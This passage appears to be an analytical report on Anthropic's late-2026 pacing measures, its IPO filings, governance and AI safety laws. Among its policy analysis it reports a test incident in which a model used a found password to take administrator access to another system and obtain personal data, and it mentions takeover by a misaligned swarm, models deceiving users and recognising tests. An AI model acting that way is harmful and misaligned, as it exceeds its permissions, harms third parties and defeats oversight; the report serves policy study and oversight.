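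Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable. He says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that safe AI is possible. He and Lifland agree that time is valuable. They disagree mostly about how much time alignment needs, and no existing measurement could settle that question.

The table lists the main claims in Amodei's world model and how someone could test them.

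| Claim | Possible test | When |
|---|---|---|
| AI progress has sped up, mainly because AI helps build AI | Repeated outside measurements of how fast models improve | Partly done in November 2026 |
| A misaligned swarm could take over the internet | Trials on a sealed copy of a large network | March to September 2027 |
| US developers are a few months apart, and 6 to 12 months ahead of China | Comparisons of released models, plus inside access for the rest | Now |
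| AI may soon be able to build its successor without people | A complete development cycle with no human help | "Near future" |
| An extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk | Evidence that alignment research is making misbehaviour rarer | No date |
| It is possible to build AI safely | None that people agree on | No date |

The claim about China already has some support. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026, and that it said in October that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. That gap of about eight months is within Amodei's range, but it covers only one skill, and both dates reflect what companies chose to disclose.

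### Leading in order to be copied

Amodei's case for keeping Anthropic at the front is the "Race to the Top". He expects rivals to adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, match practices that attract good staff, and face better public oversight once Anthropic has shared its own analyses of risk. When a recruit joins because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. He insists that the "Race to the Top" doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

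Mowshowitz likes this mechanism but suspects that some candidates cite a practice to show that they would fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how much recruits care about it. Outsiders can see whether a rival adopted a safeguard after Anthropic did, but it is harder to tell whether the rival would have adopted it anyway.

Amodei concedes "a real tension" in the strategy, because leading also accelerates the field. He thinks a company in second place keeps some of its influence, so the benefit to weigh against the acceleration is only the extra influence that comes with being first. For example, if Anthropic would have 80% as much influence in second place, the remaining 20% would have to be worth the earlier arrival of dangerous models. Amodei cites the company's record as evidence, but in this argument he doesn't estimate the extra influence or the acceleration.

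The delay could provide some evidence about how much Anthropic needs to be in the lead. If it falls behind for a few months and rivals keep copying its practices, it needs the lead less than its strategy suggests.

### When Anthropic says it would slow or stop

Amodei's essays and other remarks from late 2026 contain several slowing conditions, some much firmer than others:

- Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe that AI can be built safely.
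- It will delay pretraining beyond January if it isn't satisfied with its progress on security and alignment.
- It won't make new frontier models generally available until its misuse classifiers improve.
- It will keep each model that advances the frontier out of capability research for 14 days, and may lengthen the wait.
- It may make sense to slow or stop certain deployments to limit job disruption, or to limit AI's ability to develop more powerful systems by itself, as Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026) reports him saying.
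- Developers in democratic countries should agree on limits to the rate of progress, though some forms of coordination would need government support for legal reasons.

The Responsible Scaling Policy also calls for a delay when Anthropic has a clear lead, but that condition will rarely apply if US companies are only a few months apart.

The promise to stop has the largest consequences and is the hardest to apply. It fits the unilateral-slowing argument, because in the worked example a developer would gain no safety by staying ahead if careful leadership, hasty leadership and a rival's leadership all carried a 10% risk. But bad news can hardly disprove the belief that safe AI is possible, because after any accident a developer can say that somebody built the model badly and that a better team would succeed. Amodei read the Hugging Face attack this way, as a reason for more prudence. He also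 states the belief as a yes-or-no matter, so his confidence could fall from 95% to 60% and he would still think that safe AI is possible.

Anthropic could make the belief testable by specifying beforehand what evidence would count against it. For example, it might say it would stop if three successive generations of models deceived their users at a steady or rising rate despite serious efforts to train the deception away, or if models learned to recognise tests so well that nobody could measure their behaviour any longer. The details are debatable, but conditions like these would let a third party check in 2028 whether they had been met.

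### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic wants to use the weeks before pretraining starts in January to protect the new model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and to improve its alignment. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic is revising its reinforcement learning environments and pretraining data. Anthropic now requires its most sensitive models to be trained and run on tightly restricted computing clusters.

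Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, writes that the company had also moved dozens of technical employees from its core capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards. More than 100 others were following, including several of the most senior capability leads. These moves may be easier to verify than the delay itself, because more than 100 people know whether their own jobs have changed since September.

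Anthropic says it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Outsiders can tell little from that number about how secure the systems are now, because they don't know how serious the flaws were or how many remain.

The hold on releases is separate from the training delay. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in the general release of new frontier models, and Constantin says it delayed some launches. Anthropic also postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Outsiders can see whether a new model goes on general sale. But they would need a target for the classifiers, such as the share of dangerous requests the classifiers must catch, to know whether Anthropic had ended the hold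 because the classifiers improved or because it wanted the revenue.

Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*, a newsletter post on the second essay, that Amodei presents the voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. Anthropic could therefore end them without breaking a promise.

### What six weeks cost

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close, and it is nearly half of a three-month lead. But smaller-scale research continued during the delay, and a team that spends six weeks improving its training methods may train a better model when it does start. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei says in a note in the essay that this research will offset some of the delay, though by no means all of it.

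Lifland's forecasting model gives a median estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by two or three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. Both men could be right, because they are measuring different things. Anthropic's next product might come out almost six weeks late, while the date at which AI can do all of Anthropic's research barely moves, because it depends on years of accumulated work.

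The delay may still make the next model safer, since a thief can't steal weights that don't exist yet, and Anthropic can repair its defences before training starts. To judge whether the delay helped, outsiders would need the results of Anthropic's security and alignment tests from November and from when the run begins.

### The fourteen-day wait

Under the 14-day rule, a model that advances the frontier can't help with research into more capable successors until two weeks after its training ends. Amodei wants this to become a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, so that people have time to study each new model before it helps build the next. He thinks the law should at first require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend.

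How much a wait slows progress depends on how much the new model would have helped. Suppose a new model lets Anthropic do research *s* times as fast as it could with the old one. Fourteen days of work at the old speed would have taken 14/*s* days at the new speed, so the wait costs

14 × (1 − 1/*s*) days.

The developer loses about 2.3 days if the new model makes research 20% faster, and 7 days if it doubles the speed. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, it would lose 10 to 15 days in the first case and 30 to 45 in the second. The rule has the most effect when AI contributes most to its own development, which is sensible for a rule meant to limit speed.

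The wait also recurs with every model generation. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes six more generations before people lose control. At 14 days per generation, that gives 84 days, which he finds almost absurdly inadequate. The same calculation for a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days gives 12 to 18 months, close to the year or two that Amodei wants. But Häggström assumes, generously to Amodei, that no progress happens during a wait, when in practice people and older models keep working.

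Lifland's estimates account for more of this and are much lower. If Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait as AI took over its research, he expects that the wait would delay AI that matches top human researchers by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. For the 60- to 90-day wait in Amodei's proposed law, Lifland's median estimates are about two months for the first and three and a half to five months for the second. He stresses that these estimates are highly uncertain. If he is roughly right, the legally required wait alone would provide less than half of the shortest delay that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the risk.

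Häggström mainly objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do too. He believes a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its rivals do. Amodei can reply that waiting 60 to 90 days would use up most of a lead that rarely exceeds a few months. That is a reason not to wait 90 days without its competitors, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic chose 14 days rather than 30.

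### Who decides what counts as safety work

The 14-day rule exempts work on safety and security. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic will use a new model for such work during the wait if it has cleared the model as safe for internal use. The exemption is reasonable, since a powerful model may be the best tool for finding flaws in itself or in the company's network, but Anthropic decides which projects qualify.

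The rule covers research "aimed at" improving capabilities, and much of the work could be classified either way. Suppose a team uses the new model to find and remove training tasks that models pass by cheating. The next model will probably be more honest, and probably also better at programming because it had to solve the problems. The team's purpose decides whether the project may go ahead, even if the gain in capability is the same either way.

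Tech Trenches points out that an evaluator could judge where the line falls, as the essay suggests, but that Amodei doesn't say anyone will check the 14 days or log which jobs used the model. A log would be simple to keep, and an embedded evaluator could then read a sample of the jobs and ask whether any of their results went into training the next model before the wait ended.

It is also unclear when the 14 days begin. Developers save versions of a model throughout training, and a version from the last week might be nearly as useful for research as the finished one. If the rule covers only the finished model, Anthropic could use the earlier version before the wait starts. If the company would have spent a week testing a new model before using it widely anyway, the rule delays that use by only one week.

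### The law Amodei wants

Amodei argues that only a law can ensure that developers in general comply. He proposes five principles for companies at or near the frontier:

1. Companies assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or third parties they license, test frontier models. The government can block a release, a training run or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk, under a defined procedure.
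3. Embedded evaluators check each company's safety practices.
4. A waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days applies before a significantly more capable model can help to improve future ones.
5. The government can block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

Anthropic now decides for itself whether it is satisfied. Under the second and fifth principles, an agency would make that judgement. States could go further than the federal law in most areas, and a company that had complied could still be liable for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz strongly agrees with both of these last two points.

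Lifland supports the first three principles. He doubts that any procedure could free the government from making contested judgements, because the science of risk assessment is too weak, but he would still rather leave them to the government than to the companies. He would replace capability thresholds with a cap on the computing power that developers may use for AI research, which an inspector could measure without deciding how safe a model is. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the regulators who would control it. He also fears that established companies would write the rules to keep newcomers out.

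Anthropic had asked for much less six weeks earlier. Its draft bill, which it had been pitching in Congress and which leaked in October, would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model. According to Tech Trenches, the grounds were an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that Amodei's ideas about pacing were so new that the company was still working out whether and how to turn them into policy language. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, but still considers it a very bad sign that Anthropic offered such a draft as late as September.

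Legislation may also come too late for the swarm forecast. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. If Congress takes a year to pass a law, the window from March to September 2027 will have passed with only voluntary measures in force.

### A missed schedule or a decision to wait

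Anthropic published no training schedule before the delay, so some critics suspect that it missed an internal date. Freedom Bunker reproduces a post on X accusing the company of rebranding a missed schedule as "heroic moral restraint". The prospectus is evidence against this, because it had already described the delay as a choice. An evaluator could also check whether the computers, data and code for the run were ready in November, because if they were, Anthropic chose to wait.

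The end of the delay is harder for outsiders to assess than its beginning, because only Anthropic decides whether it is satisfied with the new security. If Anthropic told an evaluator in December which tests the security had to pass, the evaluator could report in January whether it had passed them. Without such a list, outsiders could not tell whether the security work was complete if the training run began in January.

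Another complaint is that Anthropic kept releasing products. Claude Opus 5.5 appeared ten days after the first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's most powerful models to date, followed on 9 November. Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, told CNBC, "We called for pacing, not pausing." Her reply is consistent with Amodei's statement in September that pacing doesn't mean halting training or technical progress. But he also wrote that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models. METR's study ended in late October, too early to show much of any effect from the delay. If a second study in 2027 finds Anthropic's models improving at least as fast as before, the company will have paused some work without slowing that rate.

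Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but this is weak evidence that investors saw little cost in waiting. Tech Trenches notes that the index company MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes at that day's close, so index funds had to buy it. Investors could have read about the delay in the prospectus a month earlier. The same essay also contained good commercial news. Amodei wrote that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own and that Claude had accelerated the work. Mynavi News reports that shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell during the day.

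### The precedent of Mythos

Anthropic's best evidence that it will give something up for safety is its decision earlier in the year to hold back its Mythos-class models. It had them in February but made them generally available only in June, once it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them. In October, Amodei answered a critic, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, by listing this among nine decisions that he said had cost the company commercially and made AI safer. He wrote that Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

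Outsiders can verify more about the hold on Mythos Preview than about the training delay. Anthropic announced in April that it was withholding the model from the public, its partners had the model, and anyone could see when a Mythos-class model went on general sale in June. Only the February date rests on the company's word. The hold was also probably expensive. According to a commentary quoted by Willison (2026), developers recover much of a frontier model's high training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up, so each week of delay leaves less time to do so. The protection was imperfect, since an unauthorised group got into Mythos on the day of the announcement.

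The precedent is weaker evidence about the pace of development, because a company that withholds a model from customers can still use it in its own research. For months before release, the model may speed up work on its successor. The 14-day rule addresses this, but for a much shorter time than the four months customers waited.

Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with sometimes doing the right thing at some near-term sacrifice, but says that at other times it doesn't, and that circumstances can force its decisions in ways that aren't obvious from outside. Outsiders therefore can't treat every sacrifice as proof of restraint, since a company might hold back a model both for safety and because it lacks the computing power to serve it to everyone. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that people's judgment of the company depends on how hard they think the problem is. Anthropic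 has faults it can fix if competent operations and real concern for safety are enough. He believes the problem requires much more than that, in which case the outlook is grim for everyone, even with a six-week delay.

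## What securities law and AI safety law make developers disclose

Anthropic chose what to put into its essays and safety framework. It had less freedom with the prospectus for its share offering, which became public on 26 October 2026, because US securities law governs what a prospectus must contain and lets investors sue over errors in it. Safety laws now require developers to publish or file other information. Each kind of law reveals part of why a company trains as fast as it does, although legislators wrote securities law to protect investors and the safety laws to protect people whom a model might hurt.

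### Why a prospectus differs from an essay

Section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue if a company's registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus, misstated a material fact or left out a fact that readers needed to avoid being misled. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. Rule 10b-5, the general ban on securities fraud, can apply to what a chief executive writes in public, but then the investor must show that the executive lied or was reckless. Amodei's November essay, which appeared 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, therefore also carries some legal risk.

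In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that even an opinion in a registration statement can mislead investors if the company doesn't hold it or omits important facts about its basis. Suppose a developer told investors it believed its nearest rival was careless, but its internal assessment rated the rival as the more careful of the two. If the point was material, investors could sue, and a court could order the company to hand over the assessment. Few other procedures let an outsider test whether a developer believes what it says about its rivals. But a developer can avoid this test by saying nothing to investors about how careful its rivals are.

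A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. For an uncertain event, courts weigh both its probability and its size. Even so, a small chance of human extinction may not be material, because it gives investors no financial reason to prefer one asset over another. As Mowshowitz remarks, if AI kills everyone, Anthropic's shares and its bonds will perform identically. Investors therefore have little use for an estimate of the chance of extinction, although it is the estimate everyone else would most like to see.

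The penalty also depends on the share price. Section 11 damages are the price the buyer paid, capped at the offering price, minus what the share is worth when the buyer sues. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, and they opened 34% higher, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). The shares would have to fall by about a quarter from there before anyone could recover damages under this formula.

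Companies also write risk factors defensively, because it is harder to sue them over a risk they disclosed. Anthropic wrote in its IPO filing that it "cannot assure" investors that it will achieve its Company Purpose. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists of risks are common. A reader therefore can't infer from a warning that the company thinks the event is likely. Anthropic also declined to comment on the filing to the Los Angeles Times, citing rules that restrict what a company may say during an offering (*Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, 2026).

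Risk warnings are more informative when the event has already occurred. In a 2021 case against Alphabet, a US appeals court held that a company can mislead investors by presenting a risk as hypothetical after it has happened. A company that warns of delays therefore has a strong reason to disclose a delay it has already decided on. The same applies to accidents. In its filing, Anthropic described four models that reached real computer systems during safety tests, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours, because an outside testing partner had left them connected to the internet. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026), relaying Reuters, reports that the company had not disclosed these incidents before. In one of them, an early version of a model found a stored password, used it to gain administrator access to someone else's system, and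 obtained an individual's personal data.

### What Anthropic told investors about its speed

A confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus contains some of the plainest language about racing. Wang and Soni (2026) reported on the draft for Reuters in September, in *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*. Anthropic wrote that new models drive customers' usage and therefore revenue, and that staying at the frontier requires a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases. It called safety work "resource-intensive", said its returns were unclear, and said the company had to divide limited funds between computing power, expensive staff and safety.

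The public version shows that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. Anthropic wouldn't necessarily lose that revenue if it released nothing for six months, because customers with nowhere better to go would keep using the older models. But they would leave if a rival released something better in the meantime, so the same gap between releases costs a developer much more when it slows down alone than when everyone does. An outsider would need to know how quickly customers move between companies, because the figure only shows how quickly they move to new models.

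Anthropic also told investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with rivals that don't accept similar limits. This is close to premises 2 and 3 of the unilateral-slowing argument, that rivals continue and the developer that slowed falls behind. Anthropic did not estimate how far it might fall behind, and the passages TechCentral.ie quotes do not name any such rival. The statement is about harm to Anthropic's business and does not address whether the world would be in more danger.

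The accounts offer some evidence of hurry. In its amended filing of 2 November, Anthropic reported an operating loss of $567 million for the third quarter (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). One main cause was $5.0 billion of computing power on short-term contracts, which Anthropic said costs significantly more than computing power ordered years ahead. A company that pays extra to get computing power sooner presumably expects to lose more by waiting. But the computers may have served customers rather than training runs, and an outsider would need to know the split to learn anything about the pace of development. Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. TechCentral.ie notes that it must pay at least $417 billion of this however the business fares, which makes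 any long pause more expensive.

Anthropic told investors it had delayed pretraining a new frontier model by more than a month to better protect the model's weights from theft. Hindustan Times describes this as a pause in training, but EconoTimes and Amodei's essay both describe a delayed start.

### A change of assessment in eight days

The amendments give a short, dated history of Anthropic's belief about a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Meeting it requires, among other things, that the pace of progress double.

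- **2 November.** Anthropic wrote that internal estimates and its expectations for future models showed that it "may imminently meet" the definition.
- **9 November.** The system card for Mythos 5.2, the document that reports the model's test results, stated that Anthropic didn't consider this model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".
- **10 November.** In a second amendment, Anthropic wrote that it had determined that the threshold was met. It based this on the models it expected and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

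Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the last two statements can both be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where Anthropic expects its research to go. Nine days before trading began, Anthropic disclosed what it believed about its next models in an amendment written for investors. Outsiders could not have learned this from test results on Mythos 5.2.

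The determination also matters under Anthropic's own rules, because meeting the threshold can make a model "highly capable", a label that determines the company's duties to delay and to submit to outside review. Outsiders can now ask which of those duties Anthropic thinks it has triggered, but they still cannot check the forecast without the internal estimates.

Anthropic admitted in the first amendment that it had not always recognised a significant acceleration promptly and might fail to do so again, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays TechCrunch. The admission is serious because the company's safeguards depend on noticing when development speeds up. It also weakens any promise to slow down once progress becomes too fast, because the company might notice too late.

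### Mowshowitz's reading of the filing

Mowshowitz drew ten conclusions from the October version, four of which concern speed and control. The passages that news outlets have quoted support some of these conclusions better than others.

He says that Anthropic downplays existential risk and mentions it only briefly, in the passive voice. The quoted warnings fit this fairly well. Anthropic wrote that advanced AI systems in general could pose existential risks "if not developed and deployed responsibly", without saying who might be irresponsible. It was more direct about lesser harms, where it named its own models as a danger. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* carries an Associated Press report that quotes Anthropic's warning that AI might progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". Wang and Soni report the most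 specific number, which came from an employee, safety researcher Evan Hubinger, who put the chance that AI kills humanity within a decade at more than 10%.

Mowshowitz also concludes that Anthropic won't pace the frontier on its own. He says it will accept embedded evaluators but wants the rest to apply to the whole industry. This agrees with Amodei's first essay about Anthropic's position on pacing in October, but it is too strong as a description of what the company did, because the same filing discloses a training delay that no rival had agreed to match.

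His most striking claim is that the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", which he equates with recursive self-improvement, and that Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Anthropic qualified that equation in a later amendment, writing that it didn't currently expect to be able to use Claude safely to design and build frontier models without meaningful human oversight, and that it was considering changing its policy to keep people in control. A company can have AI do most of its research and still keep people in charge of it, at least for a while. But if its success depends on automating more of the research each year, human oversight will be one of the things that slow it down.

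The fourth conclusion, that the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, depends on the details of the share structure described below.

### The filing beside the essays

**Release cadence.** Amodei wrote in September that developers must improve their models more slowly, while Anthropic was telling investors that a steady stream of releases is part of staying at the frontier. Anthropic addressed the apparent contradiction when it launched Opus 5.5. Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, a Swedish report, quotes its explanation that the call to slow down rested largely on its expectation that developers could soon train models able to fully automate AI research, and did not refer to today's models. On this reading, the two statements differ in emphasis. They will conflict if the models customers expect next are the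 ones Amodei wants developers to approach slowly, and the determination of 10 November suggests that Anthropic thinks models of that kind are near.

**Slowing alone.** The October filing and the September essay both say that most pacing should be joint. In the November essay, Anthropic went further and adopted the 14-day wait and the hold on general releases by itself. This could be an ordinary change of policy, which outsiders can see from the dated documents. But if Anthropic had already decided on these steps when it sold its shares, it had a fuller plan than it gave investors. The dates of the internal decisions would show which is true. Even if the plan was fuller, the difference may not have been material, since the share price rose on the day of the essay.

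The two accounts come closest to conflict over recursive self-improvement. If Mowshowitz reads the filing correctly, Anthropic tells investors that it must use AI to build better AI or lose to its rivals, while Amodei tells the public that the law should limit how fast companies do this. The two positions are compatible if the limit binds every developer, since a wait of 60 to 90 days for all of them leaves their order roughly unchanged. A limit that Anthropic accepts alone is compatible with what it tells investors only if the limit is short enough to do the company little harm. This may help explain why Anthropic chose 14 days for itself and recommended 60 to 90 for the law.

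Anthropic and Amodei also gave slightly different reasons for the training delay. Anthropic told investors it was concerned about theft of the weights, while Amodei wrote of both security and alignment. Theft is easier to explain to shareholders, since a stolen model is a lost asset. The difference affects how outsiders should judge the January run. If the delay was meant to prevent theft, Anthropic needs to show that its defences have improved, and if alignment was also a purpose, that its models behave better too.

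### Who can overrule the Trust

An outsider can check claims about governance more easily than anything else in the filing, because they are legal terms and not forecasts. Anthropic filed its certificate of incorporation, the document that creates its classes of shares, along with the prospectus. Mowshowitz describes the main classes as follows:

| Class | Who holds it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
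| A | The public | Votes on ordinary questions and has a claim on profits |
| F | The founders, as a group | A single share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, however many other shares exist |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects directors who will form a majority of the board, with a complication over one seat |
| E | Employees | Votes on special matters only, mostly in proportion to the shares each employee has pledged to charity |
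| N | Google, Amazon and a charitable fund | Like Class A, without votes |

The founders would win a vote on an ordinary matter by 50.1 to 49.9 even if every other holder voted against them. The Los Angeles Times concludes that public shareholders will have no voice in how the company is run. The Trust's influence comes from the board seats it fills, and Mowshowitz says the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees side with them. Once enough founders have left, their control ends and the Trust will run the company.

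Amodei, the chief executive, needs the consent of the board and the Trust for a Risk Report that relies heavily on rivals' conduct. The Trust can refuse, but he is also a founder, and a determined group of founders with the staff's support could presumably change the arrangement that lets it refuse. Employees could act as a check by withholding that support, and possibly a good one, since they know more about the models than the trustees do. They would be a weaker check if they shared the founders' view of rivals, as people who chose to work for the same company often do.

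EconoTimes reports that Anthropic's directors must weigh shareholders' interests alongside those of other people the company affects and its public-benefit purpose, and that Anthropic warns investors this could reduce the value of their shares. Slowing development at shareholders' expense therefore wouldn't in itself breach the directors' duties. Public shareholders could sell in response, but they couldn't outvote the founders. Anthropic would have a hard time arguing that its owners force it to race.

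### Six per cent of research computing

Anthropic didn't tell investors how much it spends on safety research. According to Wang and Soni, it had separately disclosed in September that safety work used about 6% of its research computing in one sampled week of July.

The 6% figure covers one week that Anthropic chose, and it is a share of research computing only. If half of Anthropic's computing went to serving customers that week, safety research used 3% of the total. Anthropic also decided which projects counted as safety work, as it does under the 14-day rule, and that choice could change the figure considerably. Much safety work needs people more than computers, so the share of staff working on safety could be higher than 6%.

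Still, the figure lets outsiders estimate how much a larger safety share would slow other research. Doubling the share to 12% would cut the computing left for other research from 94% to 88%. If computing were the only limit on progress, a year of that research would take 94/88 of a year, or about three and a half weeks longer. That is less than the six-week training delay. The comparison is rough, because safety researchers may not have enough good experiments to use twice the computing. But outsiders could ask a developer that says it can't spare the computing for more safety work which part of this calculation is wrong. If the developer regularly published such figures and defined its terms, they would also show whether its priorities changed when it said they had.

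### SpaceX's prospectus

SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, sold shares to the public in June 2026, so outsiders can examine a second developer's disclosures under the same law. Reporters have mostly compared SpaceX's prospectus with Anthropic's filing by length. Risk factors took up roughly 80 of the 261 pages in the main body of Anthropic's September draft (31%), and about 38 of 277 in SpaceX's (14%). In the public version of Anthropic's filing, they take up 93 of 335 pages (28%).

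Page counts are poor evidence that Anthropic takes the dangers of AI twice as seriously as SpaceX does, because they include every ordinary business risk, and a cautious law firm can lengthen a list without any change in what its client believes. SpaceX's pages also have to cover its rockets and satellites. It would be more useful to compare the companies one subject at a time, for instance by checking whether each reports having delayed a training run for safety, or describes how it decides that a model is too dangerous to release. Both companies would be liable for false statements on these subjects.

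Securities law doesn't require such disclosure from every developer. A company that stays private files no prospectus, and Altman called a stock-market listing for OpenAI "ill-advised" in 2026. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose investors have many other businesses to think about. Anthropic will have to keep disclosing, because listed companies file quarterly and annual reports. Its first annual report, due by the end of March 2027, may show what happened to the training run planned for January.

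### What the safety laws require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risk. They must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The act defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident of certain kinds will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It also protects employees who report such dangers.

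New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state revised it after passage to follow the text of California's law closely, but kept some stricter terms. Developers have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in most cases in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers.

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on the providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to fulfil them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Signatories give the European Commission's AI Office their full safety frameworks and a report on each model. They publish summaries where these are needed to assess or reduce the risks.

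| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | Framework; report with each new model | Much the same | Summaries, where needed |
| Sent to an authority | Incidents; summaries of risk from internal use | Incidents; a disclosure statement | Full framework, model reports, incidents |
| Reasons for changing the framework | Yes, within 30 days of a material change | Yes, within 30 days | Yes, in a log of changes |
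| False statements | Fine of up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Fine under the AI Act for misleading information |
| Independent check | None required | None required | Outside evaluators, with exceptions |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

The fines differ greatly in size. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was almost $17 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. The AI Act's maximum fine is 3% of the previous year's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. That would be roughly $138 million on Anthropic's 2025 revenue of nearly $4.6 billion.

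California bans AI developers from making materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. The ban applies wherever a statement appears, but it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. If a company said it had delayed a training run for safety when it had really missed a deadline, California's attorney general could argue that it had misrepresented how it manages catastrophic risk, without needing to find an investor who had lost money.

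Yet securities law may lead developers to disclose incidents that SB 53 doesn't cover. The act mostly limits critical safety incidents to those involving death, injury or the realisation of a catastrophic risk, though it also includes cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that shows increased risk. A model that breaks into a stranger's computer by taking its test instructions too far may fit none of these categories. Anthropic described such a case to investors because it could damage the company's business.

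### How far the laws reach into reasoning about rivals

These laws require developers to disclose information about the risks from their own models and about their safeguards, but none requires a developer to state how close its rivals are, how careful it thinks they are, or what would happen if it slowed down.

AI safety laws can cover a developer's claims about competition indirectly, if its own framework addresses the subject. California's SB 53 requires a company to comply with its published framework. If that framework contains something like OpenAI's adjustment clause, a false claim to have confirmed a rival's carelessness would be a false statement about compliance. But enforcing whatever companies write also gives them a reason to write less. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. The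 duty to justify changes clearly applies to the compliance framework. Anthropic did explain why it withdrew its commitment to pause, but its description of the policy as voluntary suggests that it considered the explanation optional.

Illinois's SB 315 raises the same issue. An auditor who checks whether a developer followed its framework can give the public an independent answer, which outsiders now mostly lack. But the auditor could examine the developer's beliefs about its rivals only if the framework or the law required the company to document those beliefs.

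The EU code requires developers to disclose the most about their expectations and reasoning. In its framework, a signatory must estimate when it will first have a model in a higher risk tier than any it has already built, and must state the assumptions behind the estimate. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution. In each model report, the signatory must justify its decision to proceed and describe the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. This last requirement comes close to making developers say when they would slow down, but a company whose justification fails could repair it with better safeguards and keep to its schedule.

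The public may see only a summary of this material, but the AI Office receives it from several developers. Suppose company A expects to reach the next tier in March and company B in November, while each tells the public that it can't slow down because the other is close behind. The AI Office could see that A has room to wait several months and that B has no lead to protect. It couldn't simply tell the companies this, because the AI Act obliges it to protect confidential business information, and a company's forecast of its next model is among its most valuable secrets.

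## Independent evaluators inside the companies

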